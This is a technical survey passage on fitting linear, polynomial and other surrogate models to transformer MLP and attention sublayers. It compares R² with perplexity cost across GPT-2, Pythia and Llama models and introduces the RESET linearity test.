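# System identification of transformer sublayers: linear, Volterra, block-oriented and switching surrogates

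## Transformer sublayers as systems with inputs and outputs

System identification is the engineering practice of working out what a system does by fitting simple, structured models to its inputs and outputs. It began in the late 1950s with linear models of dynamic systems, and engineers now use it on aircraft, power amplifiers, diesel engines and many other systems that are too hard to model from physics alone. The same methods suit the parts of transformers, the neural networks behind today's large language models, because a transformer is a long chain of modules that take in vectors and put out vectors. A researcher can fit a simpler model, called a surrogate, to any one of these modules and measure the error in its predictions of the module's output.

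### The parts of a layer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector of d numbers. In the smallest version of GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model that serves as the laboratory animal of this literature, d is 768. The vectors then go through a stack of layers, each with two sublayers: an attention module and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. A sublayer does not overwrite the vector at a token position. It adds its output to it, so each position carries a running sum from the bottom of the model to the top. Researchers call that running sum the residual stream. In GPT-2 the vector x_i at position i changes in two steps:

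h_i = x_i + Attention(LN(x_1), …, LN(x_i))

x_i(next) = h_i + MLP(LN(h_i))

The "x_i +" and "h_i +" are the residual connections. Some other models, including the Pythia family, which appears often in this research, apply both sublayers to the same x_i in parallel.

LN stands for layer normalisation. It subtracts the mean of a vector's entries from each entry, divides by their standard deviation, and then scales and shifts each entry by learned constants. The division makes LN nonlinear. Doubling x leaves LN(x) almost unchanged, whereas a linear map would double its output. *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (2024) sets LN aside as one of the "small but annoying nonlinearities". Anyone fitting a surrogate has to choose whether its input comes before or after LN. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (Balogh, 2026) records the MLP's input after normalisation,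 which limits the measurement to the MLP. A surrogate that started from the raw residual stream would also have to reproduce the division, and could score badly for reasons unrelated to the MLP.

The MLP has the formula

MLP(x) = W_out·φ(W_in·x + b_in) + b_out

The matrix W_in expands the vector, usually to 4d hidden values (3,072 in small GPT-2). The activation function φ acts on each hidden value separately, and W_out maps the result back to d values. GPT-2's φ is the GELU, a smooth curve close to zero for strongly negative values and close to the identity for strongly positive ones. φ is the only nonlinear part of the MLP. Without it, the two matrices would multiply into one, and the MLP would be an affine map, meaning a matrix multiplication plus a constant.

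Many newer models, Llama among them, use a gated linear unit (GLU) instead:

GLU(x) = W_out·[φ(W_gate·x) ⊙ (W_up·x)]

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and bias terms may join each product. Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, note that setting φ to the identity here leaves a bilinear layer, in which every output is a quadratic function of the input. A gated MLP therefore has multiplication between input features built into its form, which an ordinary MLP has to approximate through φ.

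Attention moves information between positions. Each attention sublayer contains several heads, and the sublayer's output is the sum of theirs. For position i, one head computes

head_i = W_O·Σ_j a_ij·(W_V·x_j), with j running from 1 to i

where W_V·x_j is the "value" at position j and the weights a_ij come from a softmax:

a_ij = exp(q_i·k_j/√d_k) / Σ_m exp(q_i·k_m/√d_k), with m running from 1 to i

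Here x_j is the normalised vector, q_i = W_Q·x_i is the query, k_j = W_K·x_j is the key, and d_k is the dimension of the query and key vectors. The weights are positive and add up to one, so the head takes a weighted average of the values, then multiplies it by one more matrix. If the weights were fixed, the whole sublayer would be linear in its inputs. It is nonlinear because the weights depend on the same vectors they average.

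### Static systems and systems with memory

Engineers distinguish static systems, whose output depends only on the present input, from systems with memory, whose output also depends on past inputs. In a transformer, token position takes the place of time. The MLP is static because it receives only the vector at one position. Attention has memory because it also uses vectors from other positions. *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* (2025) makes the same distinction, saying that tokens interact in the attention layer but not in the MLP.

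The MLP's output still depends on context, because attention has already written information about earlier tokens into the MLP's input vector. Given that vector, neighbouring tokens provide no further information about the output. Balogh (2026), in *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, added the three tokens on either side as inputs to polynomial surrogates of GPT-2's MLPs and saw no improvement, as expected of a static system.

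The distinction greatly affects the size of the problem. A surrogate for small GPT-2's MLP maps 768 numbers to 768 numbers. At the end of a 1,024-token passage, a surrogate for attention has 786,432 input numbers, and an unrestricted linear map from these to the 768 outputs would need about 600 million coefficients, nearly five times the number of parameters in the entire model. In physical systems with memory, the influence of an input often fades over time, so a surrogate can leave out old inputs. The softmax formula does not guarantee this fading, and a token 900 positions back can receive more weight than the one just before.

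### The identification loop

In *Nonlinear System Identification*, a guide for practising engineers, Schoukens and Ljung (2019) describe identification as a loop with four parts: data, a set of candidate models, an estimation method and a validation procedure.

The choice of data limits every later step of system identification. The Silverbox, a popular test system in the field, is an electronic circuit that imitates a mass on a spring that stiffens as it stretches. Schoukens, Marconato and colleagues (2014), in *System Identification in a Real World*, drove this circuit with signals of increasing strength. With weak signals, the nonlinear part of the output was 30 decibels below the linear part, or about a thirtieth of its amplitude. With strong signals, the two were equally large. The circuit's degree of nonlinearity can therefore be stated only for a specified input, and the same is true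 of an MLP.

Next the engineer picks a model family. For a sublayer the candidates include an affine map, a polynomial, a Volterra series (a polynomial in present and past inputs), block-oriented models such as the Wiener and Hammerstein types, which chain linear filters with fixed curves, and models that switch between several simple maps. Fitting then means choosing the parameters θ that minimise the squared error between the recorded outputs y_t and the model's outputs ŷ_t(θ):

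θ̂ = argmin_θ Σ_t ‖y_t − ŷ_t(θ)‖²

Validation checks the fitted model on fresh data that cover its intended use. Schoukens and Ljung treat this as a pragmatic judgement about whether the model solves the user's problem. Often it doesn't, and the engineer then tries a richer model family or a better experiment. Schoukens and Ljung use the term "structural model error" for the error that remains because the model family does not contain the true system, and they warn that it often outweighs noise in nonlinear work.

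### Why fit a model to something whose weights are known?

Anyone with the weights of an open model can compute a sublayer's output exactly for any input, so estimating the sublayer from data can seem pointless.

The formula for a sublayer is exact, but it is long and covers all possible inputs, not just those that occur in real text. One MLP in small GPT-2 has 4,722,432 parameters, while an affine surrogate has 590,592, about an eighth as many. If the surrogate gives nearly the same outputs on real text, that is a fact about the trained model that the formula does not show. Whipp (2026), in *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, fitted affine maps to the MLPs of GPT-2 and Pythia-160m, which have the same width, depth and activation function, and found that the two models differ sharply in which MLPs are close to linear. The difference must lie in the weights, but it is not practical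 to find it by reading 4.7 million numbers.

One can also calculate a surrogate directly from the weights, without fitting. Belrose and Rigg derive the best linear and quadratic approximations of an MLP this way, provided that the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution or a mixture of Gaussians. Even a method with full access to the weights needs some assumption about the data, because which approximation is best depends on the distribution of inputs being averaged over, and real activations may not be Gaussian.

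"Black box" thus describes a method and doesn't imply that the system's workings are unknown. Schoukens and Ljung place models on a scale from white, built entirely from physics, to black, built only from inputs and outputs, and they leave the choice to the user. Engineers use black-box models for well-understood systems too. The Silverbox follows a known equation, that of the forced Duffing oscillator, and *Tensor Network Kernel Machines* (2026) still uses it as a benchmark for black-box methods.

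### Two differences from engineering practice

Physical measurements contain noise. *Identification of Block-Oriented Nonlinear Systems starting from Linear Approximations* (Schoukens and Tiels, 2016) models the measured output as the true output plus a random term that is independent of the input. A linear model's error then has two components, noise and nonlinear distortion, which the engineer has to tell apart. A transformer sublayer in ordinary use has no measurement noise, so the same input gives the same output, up to rounding. Any error in a surrogate therefore comes from missing structure or from fitting it to too little data.

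This mostly helps, but it makes the textbook error bars unreliable, because they assume that errors come from noise. Errors from unmodelled nonlinearity depend on the input, and Schoukens and colleagues report that the standard theory can then understate the variance of a fitted linear model by a factor of seven or more. Refitting on different stretches of data is a safer way to estimate this variance. Whipp refitted an affine surrogate on five contiguous portions of text and found that the share of variance it explained changed little, with an average standard deviation of 0.024 across 36 MLPs.

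The other difference is that researchers have more access to a language model than engineers have to a physical system. Engineers testing an aircraft wing attach a shaker to its tip and can only shake it as hard as the airframe can withstand. A researcher with a language model can attach a "hook", a few lines of code that copy a module's input and output while text runs through the model. Whipp used hooks to collect 15,000 to 30,000 input–output pairs per MLP. The researcher can also feed in vectors of their own design instead of text. *Finite Probes Suffice* (2026) proves that well-chosen probe sequences determine the function of a stack of softmax attention layers, and that the number of probes can grow with d times the number of heads, while the number of parameters per layer grows with d². The proof omits MLPs and layer normalisation.

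Designed input vectors may lie far from anything the model produces when it processes text, and a surrogate that fits well on them may be useless on real inputs. Recorded activations avoid this problem but contain few examples of rare cases.

### Two scores that can disagree

Variance explained, written R², measures how well a surrogate reproduces the sublayer's own output on held-out data:

R² = 1 − Σ_t ‖y_t − ŷ_t‖² / Σ_t ‖y_t − ȳ‖²

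where ȳ is the mean output. A perfect surrogate scores 1, and one that always returns the mean scores 0. On held-out data the score can fall below zero. Details differ between studies. Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, divides by the total squared output without subtracting the mean, which gives credit for reproducing a constant offset, and fits whole layers, attention included. Those figures are not comparable with Whipp's.

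Researchers measure how much a surrogate damages the model by putting it in the sublayer's place, running the model on held-out text and recording the rise in perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model gives to each actual next token, so a perplexity of 40 corresponds to the uncertainty of a uniform choice among 40 tokens. Whipp reports the rise in points, and Balogh reports it as a percentage.

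A surrogate's R² can be a poor guide to how much it raises perplexity. In llama-160m, a small model of the Llama type, an affine surrogate for the first MLP explains 96% of the variance but adds 76 points of perplexity to a base of about 41. The surrogate for GPT-2's first MLP explains less of the variance, 79%, but adds only 2.6 points. Whipp then added a small bilinear term to the llama surrogate, which raised R² by 0.002 and cut the added perplexity from 76 points to 43, a reduction of over 40%.

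Part of the explanation is that R² measures the share of variance captured, and later layers may depend heavily on low-variance components. Salfati projected GPT-2's middle-layer activations onto their eight highest-variance directions, which kept about 95% of the variance, and perplexity rose from 47 to 3,441. With 256 of the 768 directions and about 99.9% of the variance, perplexity was still 145. Salfati explains this by defining a direction's importance as its variance times the model's sensitivity to it, but also says that sensitivity is roughly uniform across directions. These statements are hard to reconcile, because uniform sensitivity would make importance exactly as concentrated as variance, but the projection result doesn't depend on them.

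Pooling also hides failures, because R² sums the errors over all d output coordinates and a few coordinates with large variance can dominate the score. Whipp's affine surrogate for GPT-2's third MLP reaches an overall R² of 0.996, but the median R² for individual coordinates is 0.16. A surrogate's error enters the residual stream and changes the inputs of every later layer. When Salfati replaced five layers in sequence with linear maps, the fit fell from 0.94 to 0.60 and perplexity rose by 151 points.

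The two measures can also disagree in the opposite direction. For two MLPs of the larger TinyLlama-1.1B, affine surrogates explained just 4 to 7% of the variance, yet substituting them raised perplexity by only 2.9 to 5.1 points from a base of 19.8. A poor substitute can do little damage because the residual stream still carries the outputs of all the other sublayers. The perplexity increase from a surrogate therefore needs to be compared with the increase from deleting the sublayer. Balogh found that removing the last MLP of GPT-2 small raises perplexity by 16.9%, so a surrogate that raised it by 10% would recover less than half of what that MLP contributes.

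Fine-tuning after the swap makes it even harder to measure how much the surrogate harms the model. Whipp briefly trained the affine surrogate for GPT-2's second MLP in place, and perplexity ended 6.9 points below that of the original model, which makes the surrogate look like an improvement. But the same training applied to the original MLP lowered perplexity by 20.7 points. The change in perplexity without retraining is a cleaner measure.

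### How far the work has got

The idea of replacing a trained transformer's layers with linear maps to see what their nonlinearity contributes dates back at least to *Rewiring the Transformer with Depth-Wise LSTMs* (2020). Since then, Whipp has fitted affine and bilinear surrogates to every MLP of three small models. Balogh has fitted affine surrogates, and gates that choose between the affine map and the full MLP, in six models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. Balogh has also fitted polynomials of degree two to seven in GPT-2 small. Belrose and Rigg tested their polynomials on a classifier of handwritten digits rather than a language model.

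The more complex classical tools, such as Volterra series and Wiener models, have mainly been used with transformers for purposes other than identifying their sublayers. *Performance-Efficiency Tradeoffs in Transformers* (2025) uses the Volterra series in proofs about what transformers can approximate, and *Polynomial Denoisers on the Image Manifold* (2026) builds an image generator from Volterra modules in place of the usual sublayers. Neither fits a Volterra model to a trained sublayer. *Deep Convolutional Networks in System Identification* (2019) shows that a type of convolutional network amounts to a cascade of parallel Wiener models, but it uses the network to identify another system.

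No published study appears to have applied the full classical procedure to the sublayers of a trained language model, with designed inputs, a formal test of linearity, several competing nonlinear families and a stated rule for choosing the order. Whipp comes closest for MLPs, with an exact linear fit, cross-validation and both scores, but runs no formal test of linearity. Whipp also tries a low-rank quadratic form on all 36 MLPs and small two-layer networks on only a few. Attention has received less of this kind of analysis. *Composing Linear Layers from Irreducibles* (2025) fits compact substitutes for the query, key and value matrices but leaves the softmax, the sublayer's main nonlinearity, unchanged.

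## The best linear approximation of a sublayer

The simplest surrogate for a sublayer is an affine map, ŷ = βᵀx + α, where β is a matrix of slopes and α is a vector of constants. The sublayer's best linear approximation is the affine map with the least mean squared error, and a short formula gives it exactly. Its R² depends as much on the inputs as on the sublayer, so it doesn't measure the sublayer's linearity alone.

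### The least-squares fit

Suppose that the inputs x follow some distribution and that the sublayer turns each one into an output y. The best linear approximation minimises

E‖y − βᵀx − α‖²

where E denotes the average over that distribution. Setting the derivative with respect to α to zero gives α = E[y] − βᵀE[x], so the fitted map sends the average input to the average output. It remains to explain how x and y deviate from their averages. Write these deviations as x̃ and ỹ. Setting the derivative with respect to β to zero gives

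E[x̃x̃ᵀ]·β = E[x̃ỹᵀ]

The matrix on the left is the covariance of the inputs, and the one on the right is the covariance of the inputs with the outputs. Therefore

β = Cov(x)⁻¹Cov(x, y)

Cov(x, y) measures how each output coordinate varies with each input coordinate. The input coordinates also vary with one another, and the inverse of Cov(x) corrects for the resulting double counting. The formula holds for any sublayer, however nonlinear, if the variances are finite and Cov(x) has an inverse.

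The nonlinear residual, y − ŷ, is therefore also uncorrelated with every input coordinate. This makes the variance of the output the sum of the variances of ŷ and the residual, and R² is the variance of ŷ divided by that sum. But Schoukens and Tiels point out that the residual is not independent of the input. In a noiseless sublayer, the input determines it completely. For example, if y = |z| and z is Gaussian with mean zero, y rises equally on both sides of zero, so its correlation with z is zero. The best linear approximation is then a flat line and R² is 0, even though z determines y exactly.

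### Stein's lemma and the slope of a neuron

For Gaussian inputs the slope has a simple meaning. Let z be a neuron's pre-activation, the number that goes into its activation function φ, and let z be Gaussian with mean m and variance s². The Gaussian density p satisfies (z − m)·p(z) = −s²·p′(z). Substituting this into the covariance and integrating by parts gives

Cov(z, φ(z)) = ∫(z − m)·φ(z)·p(z) dz = −s²∫φ(z)·p′(z) dz = s²·E[φ′(z)]

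This is Stein's lemma. Dividing by the variance s² gives the least-squares slope of φ(z) on z, which is E[φ′(z)], the average derivative of the activation function over the inputs the neuron receives. Bussgang's theorem (1952) is a version of this result for signals.

Belrose and Rigg use the lemma to get the best linear approximation of a whole MLP from its weights. Each pre-activation z_i is a weighted sum of the entries of x, so if x is Gaussian, Cov(x, φ(z_i)) equals Cov(x, z_i)·E[φ′(z_i)]. The inverse of Cov(x) then cancels, and the slope matrix of the MLP (written so that it multiplies x from the left) is

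βᵀ = W_out·D·W_in

where D is a diagonal matrix holding the average derivative of each hidden neuron. In other words, the best linear approximation swaps every activation function for a straight line with that function's average slope.

### One neuron at three operating points

The ReLU is the simplest common activation function. It returns z when z is positive and zero otherwise. Its derivative is 1 or 0, so its average derivative is just the probability that z is positive. If z has variance 1, the share of the output variance that a linear map explains is

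R² = P(z > 0)² / Var(ReLU(z))

For z with mean zero the numerator is 0.25 and the denominator is 1/2 − 1/(2π), or about 0.341, which gives 73%. Moving the mean changes the answer a great deal:

| Mean of z | Probability that z > 0 (also the slope) | Output variance | R² of the linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.16 | 0.068 | 37% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.341 | 73% |
| +1 | 0.84 | 0.751 | 94% |

The activation function is the same in all three rows. With a mean of +1, most inputs fall on the straight part of the curve, and the neuron mostly passes them through. With a mean of −1, the neuron is off five times out of six, and no straight line can follow a function that is flat most of the time and occasionally rises. Changing the mean moves the neuron's operating point, the engineering term for the region where a component works. A neuron's linearity therefore depends on both the neuron and its inputs,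 and a change of bias or text can alter it.

Transformer neurons can have very different operating points. In the last MLP of GPT-2 small, Balogh found one neuron that fires on 11% of tokens and another that fires on 78%. If these were ReLUs with Gaussian inputs, a linear map would explain about 29% of the first neuron's output variance and 91% of the second's. These estimates are rough because GPT-2 uses the GELU and Balogh counts a neuron as firing when its output exceeds 0.1.

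Averaging such figures over neurons doesn't give the R² of the MLP, because W_out adds the neurons together with positive and negative weights. Consider two ReLU neurons, one receiving z and the other −z, where z has mean zero. Each is 73% linear, but their difference, ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z), is exactly z, while their sum is |z|, which has no linear part.

In *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, Balogh gives a popular explanation of why MLPs might be nearly linear. He argues that the GELU is close to linear over most of its range and that the small departures from linearity average out over thousands of hidden units. The departures may average out, but the linear parts can cancel too, leaving an output that is mostly nonlinear.

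How well a linear map fits a gated MLP also depends on the operating point. The simplest gated unit multiplies two numbers, (m₁ + u)(m₂ + v), where u and v are independent with mean zero and variance 1. The linear terms m₁v + m₂u have variance m₁² + m₂², and the product uv has variance 1. A linear map therefore explains none of the variance when both means are zero, but 89% when both are 2. So a sublayer whose formula includes multiplication can still be almost linear in use. In llama-160m, whose MLPs are all gated, Whipp measured an R² of 0.98 for the fourth MLP and 0.39 for the fifth.

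### Fitting on natural activations

Since a sublayer's linearity depends on its inputs, the researcher has to fit the surrogate on the inputs the sublayer actually receives. A neuron's mean pre-activation is its bias plus its weights times the average input vector. Zero-mean white noise would be convenient, but it removes the second term and so shifts the mean pre-activation. The ReLU example shows how much such a shift can matter.

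A Gaussian that matches the mean and covariance of the real distribution is a better approximation, but it still misses any non-Gaussian shape. A mixture of Gaussians fits the handwritten digits in Belrose and Rigg's test well, but there is less reason to expect it to fit language model activations, which contain outlier features with very large variance. In one GPT-2 MLP, Whipp found an output feature with about 100 times the variance of the median feature.

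The choice of text seems to matter less. Whipp repeated the fits on *Moby-Dick* and on a book of mathematical puzzles, and within each model the R² values of the 12 MLPs correlated at 0.95 or more with those on Wikipedia text. R² changed by 0.03 to 0.07 on average, though it changed by about 0.20 for one MLP. All three sources are English prose, so the result might not hold for code or other languages.

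Changes inside the model can be more disruptive, as the falling fit in Salfati's chain of replaced layers showed.

### Badly conditioned inputs

The formula for β requires inverting Cov(x). For transformer activations, the inverse can be sensitive to small errors in Cov(x) because the matrix has a large condition number, the ratio of the variance in its widest direction to the variance in its narrowest. Whipp gives a condition number of about 3 × 10⁷ for an early GPT-2 MLP, and Balogh gives 10⁷ to 10⁸ as typical of transformers.

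The best linear approximation's slope along a given direction is a covariance divided by the variance in that direction. If the variance is tiny, a small sampling error in the covariance becomes a large error in the slope. This has little effect on predictions for inputs like those in the fitting data, which hardly vary in that direction, but it can cause large errors for inputs that vary more.

Second, bad conditioning can make gradient descent very slow. The step size has to be small enough for the direction in which the input varies most, and at that step size the weights barely change along the directions in which it varies least. Whipp used gradient descent to train a linear layer to imitate GPT-2's second MLP. After 3,000 steps it reached an R² of about 0.25, while the exact formula gives 0.95 on the same data. The linear layer needed roughly 50,000 steps to catch up. Stopping at 3,000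 would have made a nearly linear MLP look strongly nonlinear. A low score from a trained linear baseline is therefore weak evidence of nonlinearity unless the training has clearly converged.

Ridge regression deals with the unstable slopes. It adds a penalty λ‖β‖² to the total squared error, which changes the solution to

β = (X̃ᵀX̃ + λI)⁻¹X̃ᵀỸ

where the rows of X̃ and Ỹ are the recorded deviations x̃ and ỹ. Along a direction in which the data have singular value s (s² is the number of tokens times the variance in that direction), the penalty multiplies the ordinary slope by s²/(s² + λ). Wide directions keep almost their full slope, while the slopes of very narrow ones shrink towards zero. The fit gives up a little accuracy in exchange for stability.

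Balogh uses λ = 0.01 with 10,000 tokens. This penalty halves the slope only where the input variance is as low as one millionth, so it mainly keeps the computation numerically stable and does little to prevent overfitting. Overfitting may matter for the largest model Balogh tested, which has 2,560 inputs per MLP. With Gaussian inputs and independent noise, an ordinary least-squares fit with 2,560 inputs and 10,000 samples has about a third more squared error on new data than the true best linear approximation. With 1,024 inputs the excess is about 11%. Sublayers don't meet these textbook assumptions, but it is clear enough that a small sample makes wide models look less linear than they are.

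Even exact fits vary with the sample. GPT-2's eleventh MLP scored 0.67 in Whipp's main survey, 0.74 with about twice as many tokens, and an average of 0.43 in five-fold cross-validation. But its third MLP scored 0.996 in both the survey and the cross-validation.

### How much variance affine maps explain

In Whipp's survey of three small models, R² changes irregularly with depth, and the pattern differs between models. In GPT-2, R² starts at 0.79, rises to 0.996 at the third MLP, falls to 0.22 at the ninth and rises again to 0.71 at the last, so the middle of the model is its least linear part. In Pythia-160m, it starts at 0.92, falls to 0.45 at the second MLP, and mostly rises from the fifth onwards, reaching 0.99 at the last. In Llama-160m, it is 0.96 at the first MLP and 0.90 at the last, but 0.6 or below at most of the MLPs between them.

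GPT-2 and Pythia-160m differ in linearity despite having the same width and activation function, and Whipp concludes that each model learns its linearity. The two models also differ in training data, in how they handle position and in whether attention and MLP run in parallel. The comparison therefore shows that width and activation function alone do not determine linearity, but it leaves several other explanations open.

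A high R² can also come from a good fit along one output direction or along many. Whipp measured the effective rank of each affine map, the smallest rank at which a restricted map still reaches 90% of the full map's R². GPT-2's third MLP has a near-perfect R² but an effective rank of 1. Nearly all of the explained variance lies along a single output direction, and the map fits most individual features poorly. Pythia-160m's first MLP has a lower R², 0.92, but an effective rank of 376, and the median R² of its individual output features is 0.89. The Pythia MLP is therefore the more linear of the two in the ordinary sense.

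The linear part is useful in interpretability research. Researchers train a transcoder, a wide network with only a few features active at a time, to imitate an MLP in a form people can read. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) adds a linear path from input to output beside these features. In tests on Pythia-160m, the path improved the imitation without lowering interpretability scores. Training fits the path and the features together, so the path need not equal the best linear approximation.

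### Replacing one MLP at a time

A surrogate can also be judged by how much the model's performance drops when the surrogate replaces the original component. In an early experiment of this kind, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer with Depth-Wise LSTM*, took a trained English–German translation model with six encoder layers, which read the source sentence, and six decoder layers, which write the translation. They replaced one whole layer at a time, attention included, with a linear map that they trained while the rest of the model stayed frozen. Replacing an encoder layer lowered BLEU, a score for overlap with reference translations, by 1.1 to 1.7%. Replacing either of the first two decoder layers raised BLEU very slightly, while replacing the last lowered it by 4.1%. In a variant of the model that connects its layers through a gated memory instead of residual connections, replacing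 the last decoder layer lowered BLEU by 30%, so the effect of losing a layer's nonlinearity depends on how the layers are connected.

Balogh ran the broadest study of single MLPs in language models. For each of six models, Balogh fitted ridge-regularised affine maps on 10,000 tokens of WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, then replaced one MLP at a time with its map. Layer numbers start at 0.

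| Model | Layers tested | Cheapest layer | Dearest layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium (345M parameters) | 23 of 24 | layer 8, +1.6% | layer 23, +12.3% |
| GPT-2 Large (774M) | 36 of 36 | layer 5, +0.38% | layer 31, +3.7% |
| Pythia-160M | 5 of 12 | layer 5, +8.6% | layer 2, +117.9% |
| Pythia-410M | 6 of 24 | layer 12, +3.1% | layer 6, +28.6% |
| Pythia-1B | 6 of 16 | layer 6, +7.4% | layer 2, +31.7% |
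| Pythia-2.8B | 32 of 32 | layer 10, +1.9% | layer 0, +513.2% |

The range is enormous. In GPT-2 Large, any single MLP can become a matrix multiplication for less than 4%. In Pythia-2.8B, replacing layer 10 moves perplexity from 17.7 to about 18, while replacing layer 0 moves it to about 109, which ruins the model. (A gate that picks between the affine map and the full MLP for each token lowers the costs further.)

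Some of Balogh's general statements go beyond these numbers. The introduction calls the first layer of the GPT-2 models "catastrophic" to linearise and says that the pattern holds across model sizes. But Balogh did not test layer 0 of GPT-2 Medium, and linearising it in GPT-2 Large causes a degradation of only 1.77%. Whipp's result for GPT-2 small is 2.6 points on a base of about 64, or 4%. The degradation is catastrophic in Pythia-2.8B, but not in any GPT-2 measurement. Balogh also writes that every model has middle layers with a degradation under 4%, but the lowest figures among the layers tested in Pythia-160M and Pythia-1B are 8.6% and 7.4%.

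### Is the cost really U-shaped?

Balogh describes the degradation from linearizing a layer as U-shaped over depth, high at both ends of the model and low in the middle. The full sweep of Pythia-2.8B supports this, with high degradation in layers 0 to 2 and 28 to 31 and less than 4% in each of layers 7 to 15. GPT-2 Medium fits in part, with low degradation in the middle layers and high degradation in the last one. GPT-2 Large is nearly flat, and the largest degradation among the six layers tested in Pythia-410M is at layer 6, well inside the model. One clear case and one partial case are weak evidence for the "universal principle" Balogh suggests.

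In Salfati's linear fits to whole layers of Mistral 7B, attention included, R² rises from 0.17 at the first layer to 0.93 at the last. Replacing the last layer with a linear map increased perplexity by 1.71 points, while deleting only that layer's MLP increased it by 3.05.

Even where the U-shape holds, middle layers need not be linear just because linear replacements do little harm. In GPT-2 small, the middle MLPs have the lowest R² of all. The model may instead be able to do without much of what they contribute. Salfati rounded the weights of GPT-2's MLPs to two bits, one MLP at a time, and measured how far the model's predictions moved, using the KL divergence, a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions. The shift was 1.1 for the first MLP and up to 2.1 for the third to fifth, but only 0.09 to 0.29 for the sixth to tenth. If such crude damage to an MLP barely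 matters, a poor linear approximation will also do little harm. Balogh acknowledges that a highly nonlinear MLP can still leave its layer almost linear when its output is small compared with the residual stream. The losses in performance shown in the table therefore give at most an upper bound on how much the model needs each MLP's nonlinearity, and are weak evidence of how much nonlinearity the MLP contains.

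Balogh attributes the gap between the two model families mainly to Pythia's parallel layout, which might require its MLPs to do more of the nonlinear computation. Whipp's results are evidence against this as a full explanation, because Llama-160m runs attention before the MLP, as GPT-2 does, yet replacing its first MLP nearly triples perplexity.

The evidence has other limits. The GPT-2 models date from 2019, the largest model has 2.8 billion parameters, and none of the six has the gated MLPs common in newer models. All of the text comes from Wikipedia. One author produced all of the figures, and only one of the models, Pythia-160M, also appears in Whipp's survey. The two sets of figures for that model roughly agree for layer 2, at about 53 and 56 added points of perplexity, but for layer 0 Balogh's figure works out to about 8 points and Whipp's is 52. The two authors used different fitting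 samples and evaluation set-ups, and a gap that large suggests that single entries in such tables need replication before anyone relies on them.

### An exact linear map for one input

*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) computes matrices that reproduce a language model's output almost perfectly for a given input text, which seems to show that language models are linear after all. The journal version, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025), reports relative errors below 10⁻¹³ for models of up to 14 billion parameters.

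The method relies on the fact that each operation in these models has the form A(x)·x, a matrix that depends on the input times the input itself. The Swish activation, for example, is z·sigmoid(z). Golden runs the model once, records the value of sigmoid(z) and then treats it as a constant, which leaves a constant times z. The same trick freezes the divisor in layer normalisation and the softmax weights in attention. Chaining the frozen operations gives one matrix J_i for each input token, and the output is the sum of these matrices applied to the token vectors:

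y = Σ_i J_i·x_i

These matrices have very low effective rank, and their main directions often correspond to words related to the input or to the predicted next word.

An exact match at one input is not evidence of linearity. For example, freezing the first factor of z² = z·z at z = 3 gives the linear map 3z. This map correctly gives 9 at z = 3, but at z = 4 it gives 12 instead of 16. Even at z = 3 its slope is wrong, since it is 3 and the slope of z² there is 6. Any function f, however nonlinear, has an exact linear map at any given nonzero input x, because the matrix f(x)xᵀ/‖x‖² sends x to f(x). Golden writes that the match holds only at the input in question, not in its neighbourhood, and that every new sequence needs new matrices.

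The best linear approximation uses one map for all inputs, so its error reflects the sublayer's nonlinearity. Golden uses a separate map for each input, with almost no error, and the nonlinearity lies in how the maps change between inputs. For a ReLU MLP with Gaussian inputs, the slope matrix of the best linear approximation is, by Stein's lemma, exactly the average of the frozen slope matrices over inputs. The frozen slope matrix for one input is W_out·G·W_in, where G is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each that is off. Averaging replaces each diagonal entry of G with the probability that the neuron is on.

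## Formal tests of linearity: RESET and its relatives

The R² of a linear surrogate measures how much of a sublayer's output the surrogate misses, but not whether a slightly richer model could capture the missing part. Economists have long faced the same question, because they fit linear models to noisy data and need to know whether the errors are noise or curvature. Their standard tools are significance tests, most of which fit the linear model, add nonlinear terms and check whether the error falls by more than chance would explain. The tests differ mainly in the terms they add.

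### RESET step by step

The best-known test is RESET, the regression equation specification error test, which goes back to Ramsey (1969), in *Tests for Specification Errors in Classical Linear Least-Squares Regression Analysis*. Ramsey showed that under several kinds of specification error the residuals of a linear model remain normally distributed, but their means are no longer zero. The residuals then have a predictable part, and RESET uses powers of the fitted values to find it. For one output y and an input vector x, the steps are:

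1. Fit y on x by least squares. Keep the fitted values ŷ and the residual sum of squares, RSS₀.
2. Compute ŷ² and ŷ³ for every observation.
3. Fit the larger model y = βᵀx + α + γ₂ŷ² + γ₃ŷ³ and keep its residual sum of squares, RSS₁.
4. Compute F = [(RSS₀ − RSS₁)/q] / [RSS₁/(n − p)].

Here q is the number of added terms (here two), n is the number of observations and p is the number of coefficients in the larger model. If the true function is linear and the errors are independent and normal with constant variance, F averages about 1. In a large sample it exceeds 3.0 only 5% of the time, so a test at the 5% level rejects linearity when F is above 3.0.

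The square of the fitted value, (βᵀx + α)², contains the square of every input and the product of every pair, with weights fixed by the linear fit. One extra coefficient therefore represents a very large number of possible quadratic terms. This makes RESET easy to compute, but it can also make the test fail completely.

The lecture slides *Regression Specification Error Test (RESET test)* (2014) give an example from a standard econometrics textbook. At the 5% level, RESET rejects a linear model of house prices with lot size, floor area and number of bedrooms as inputs (F = 4.67, p = 0.012). It does not reject the model when price, lot size and floor area are in logarithms (F = 2.57, p = 0.083).

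Statisticians disagree about how many powers to add. In *Re*, a reply on a Stata users' mailing list, Chakravarty (2009) cites one simulation study in which powers up to the cube did well and another that favors the square alone over powers up to the fourth. In *A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests*, Li, Cook and colleagues (2024) tried RESET on curves with different numbers of bends. Powers up to the fourth, which Ramsey recommended, had little success on the curve with the most bends. With powers up to the sixth, RESET detected the nonlinearity more often for every curve, so Li and colleagues recommend going up to the sixth.

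### Keenan, Tsay and the neural-network test

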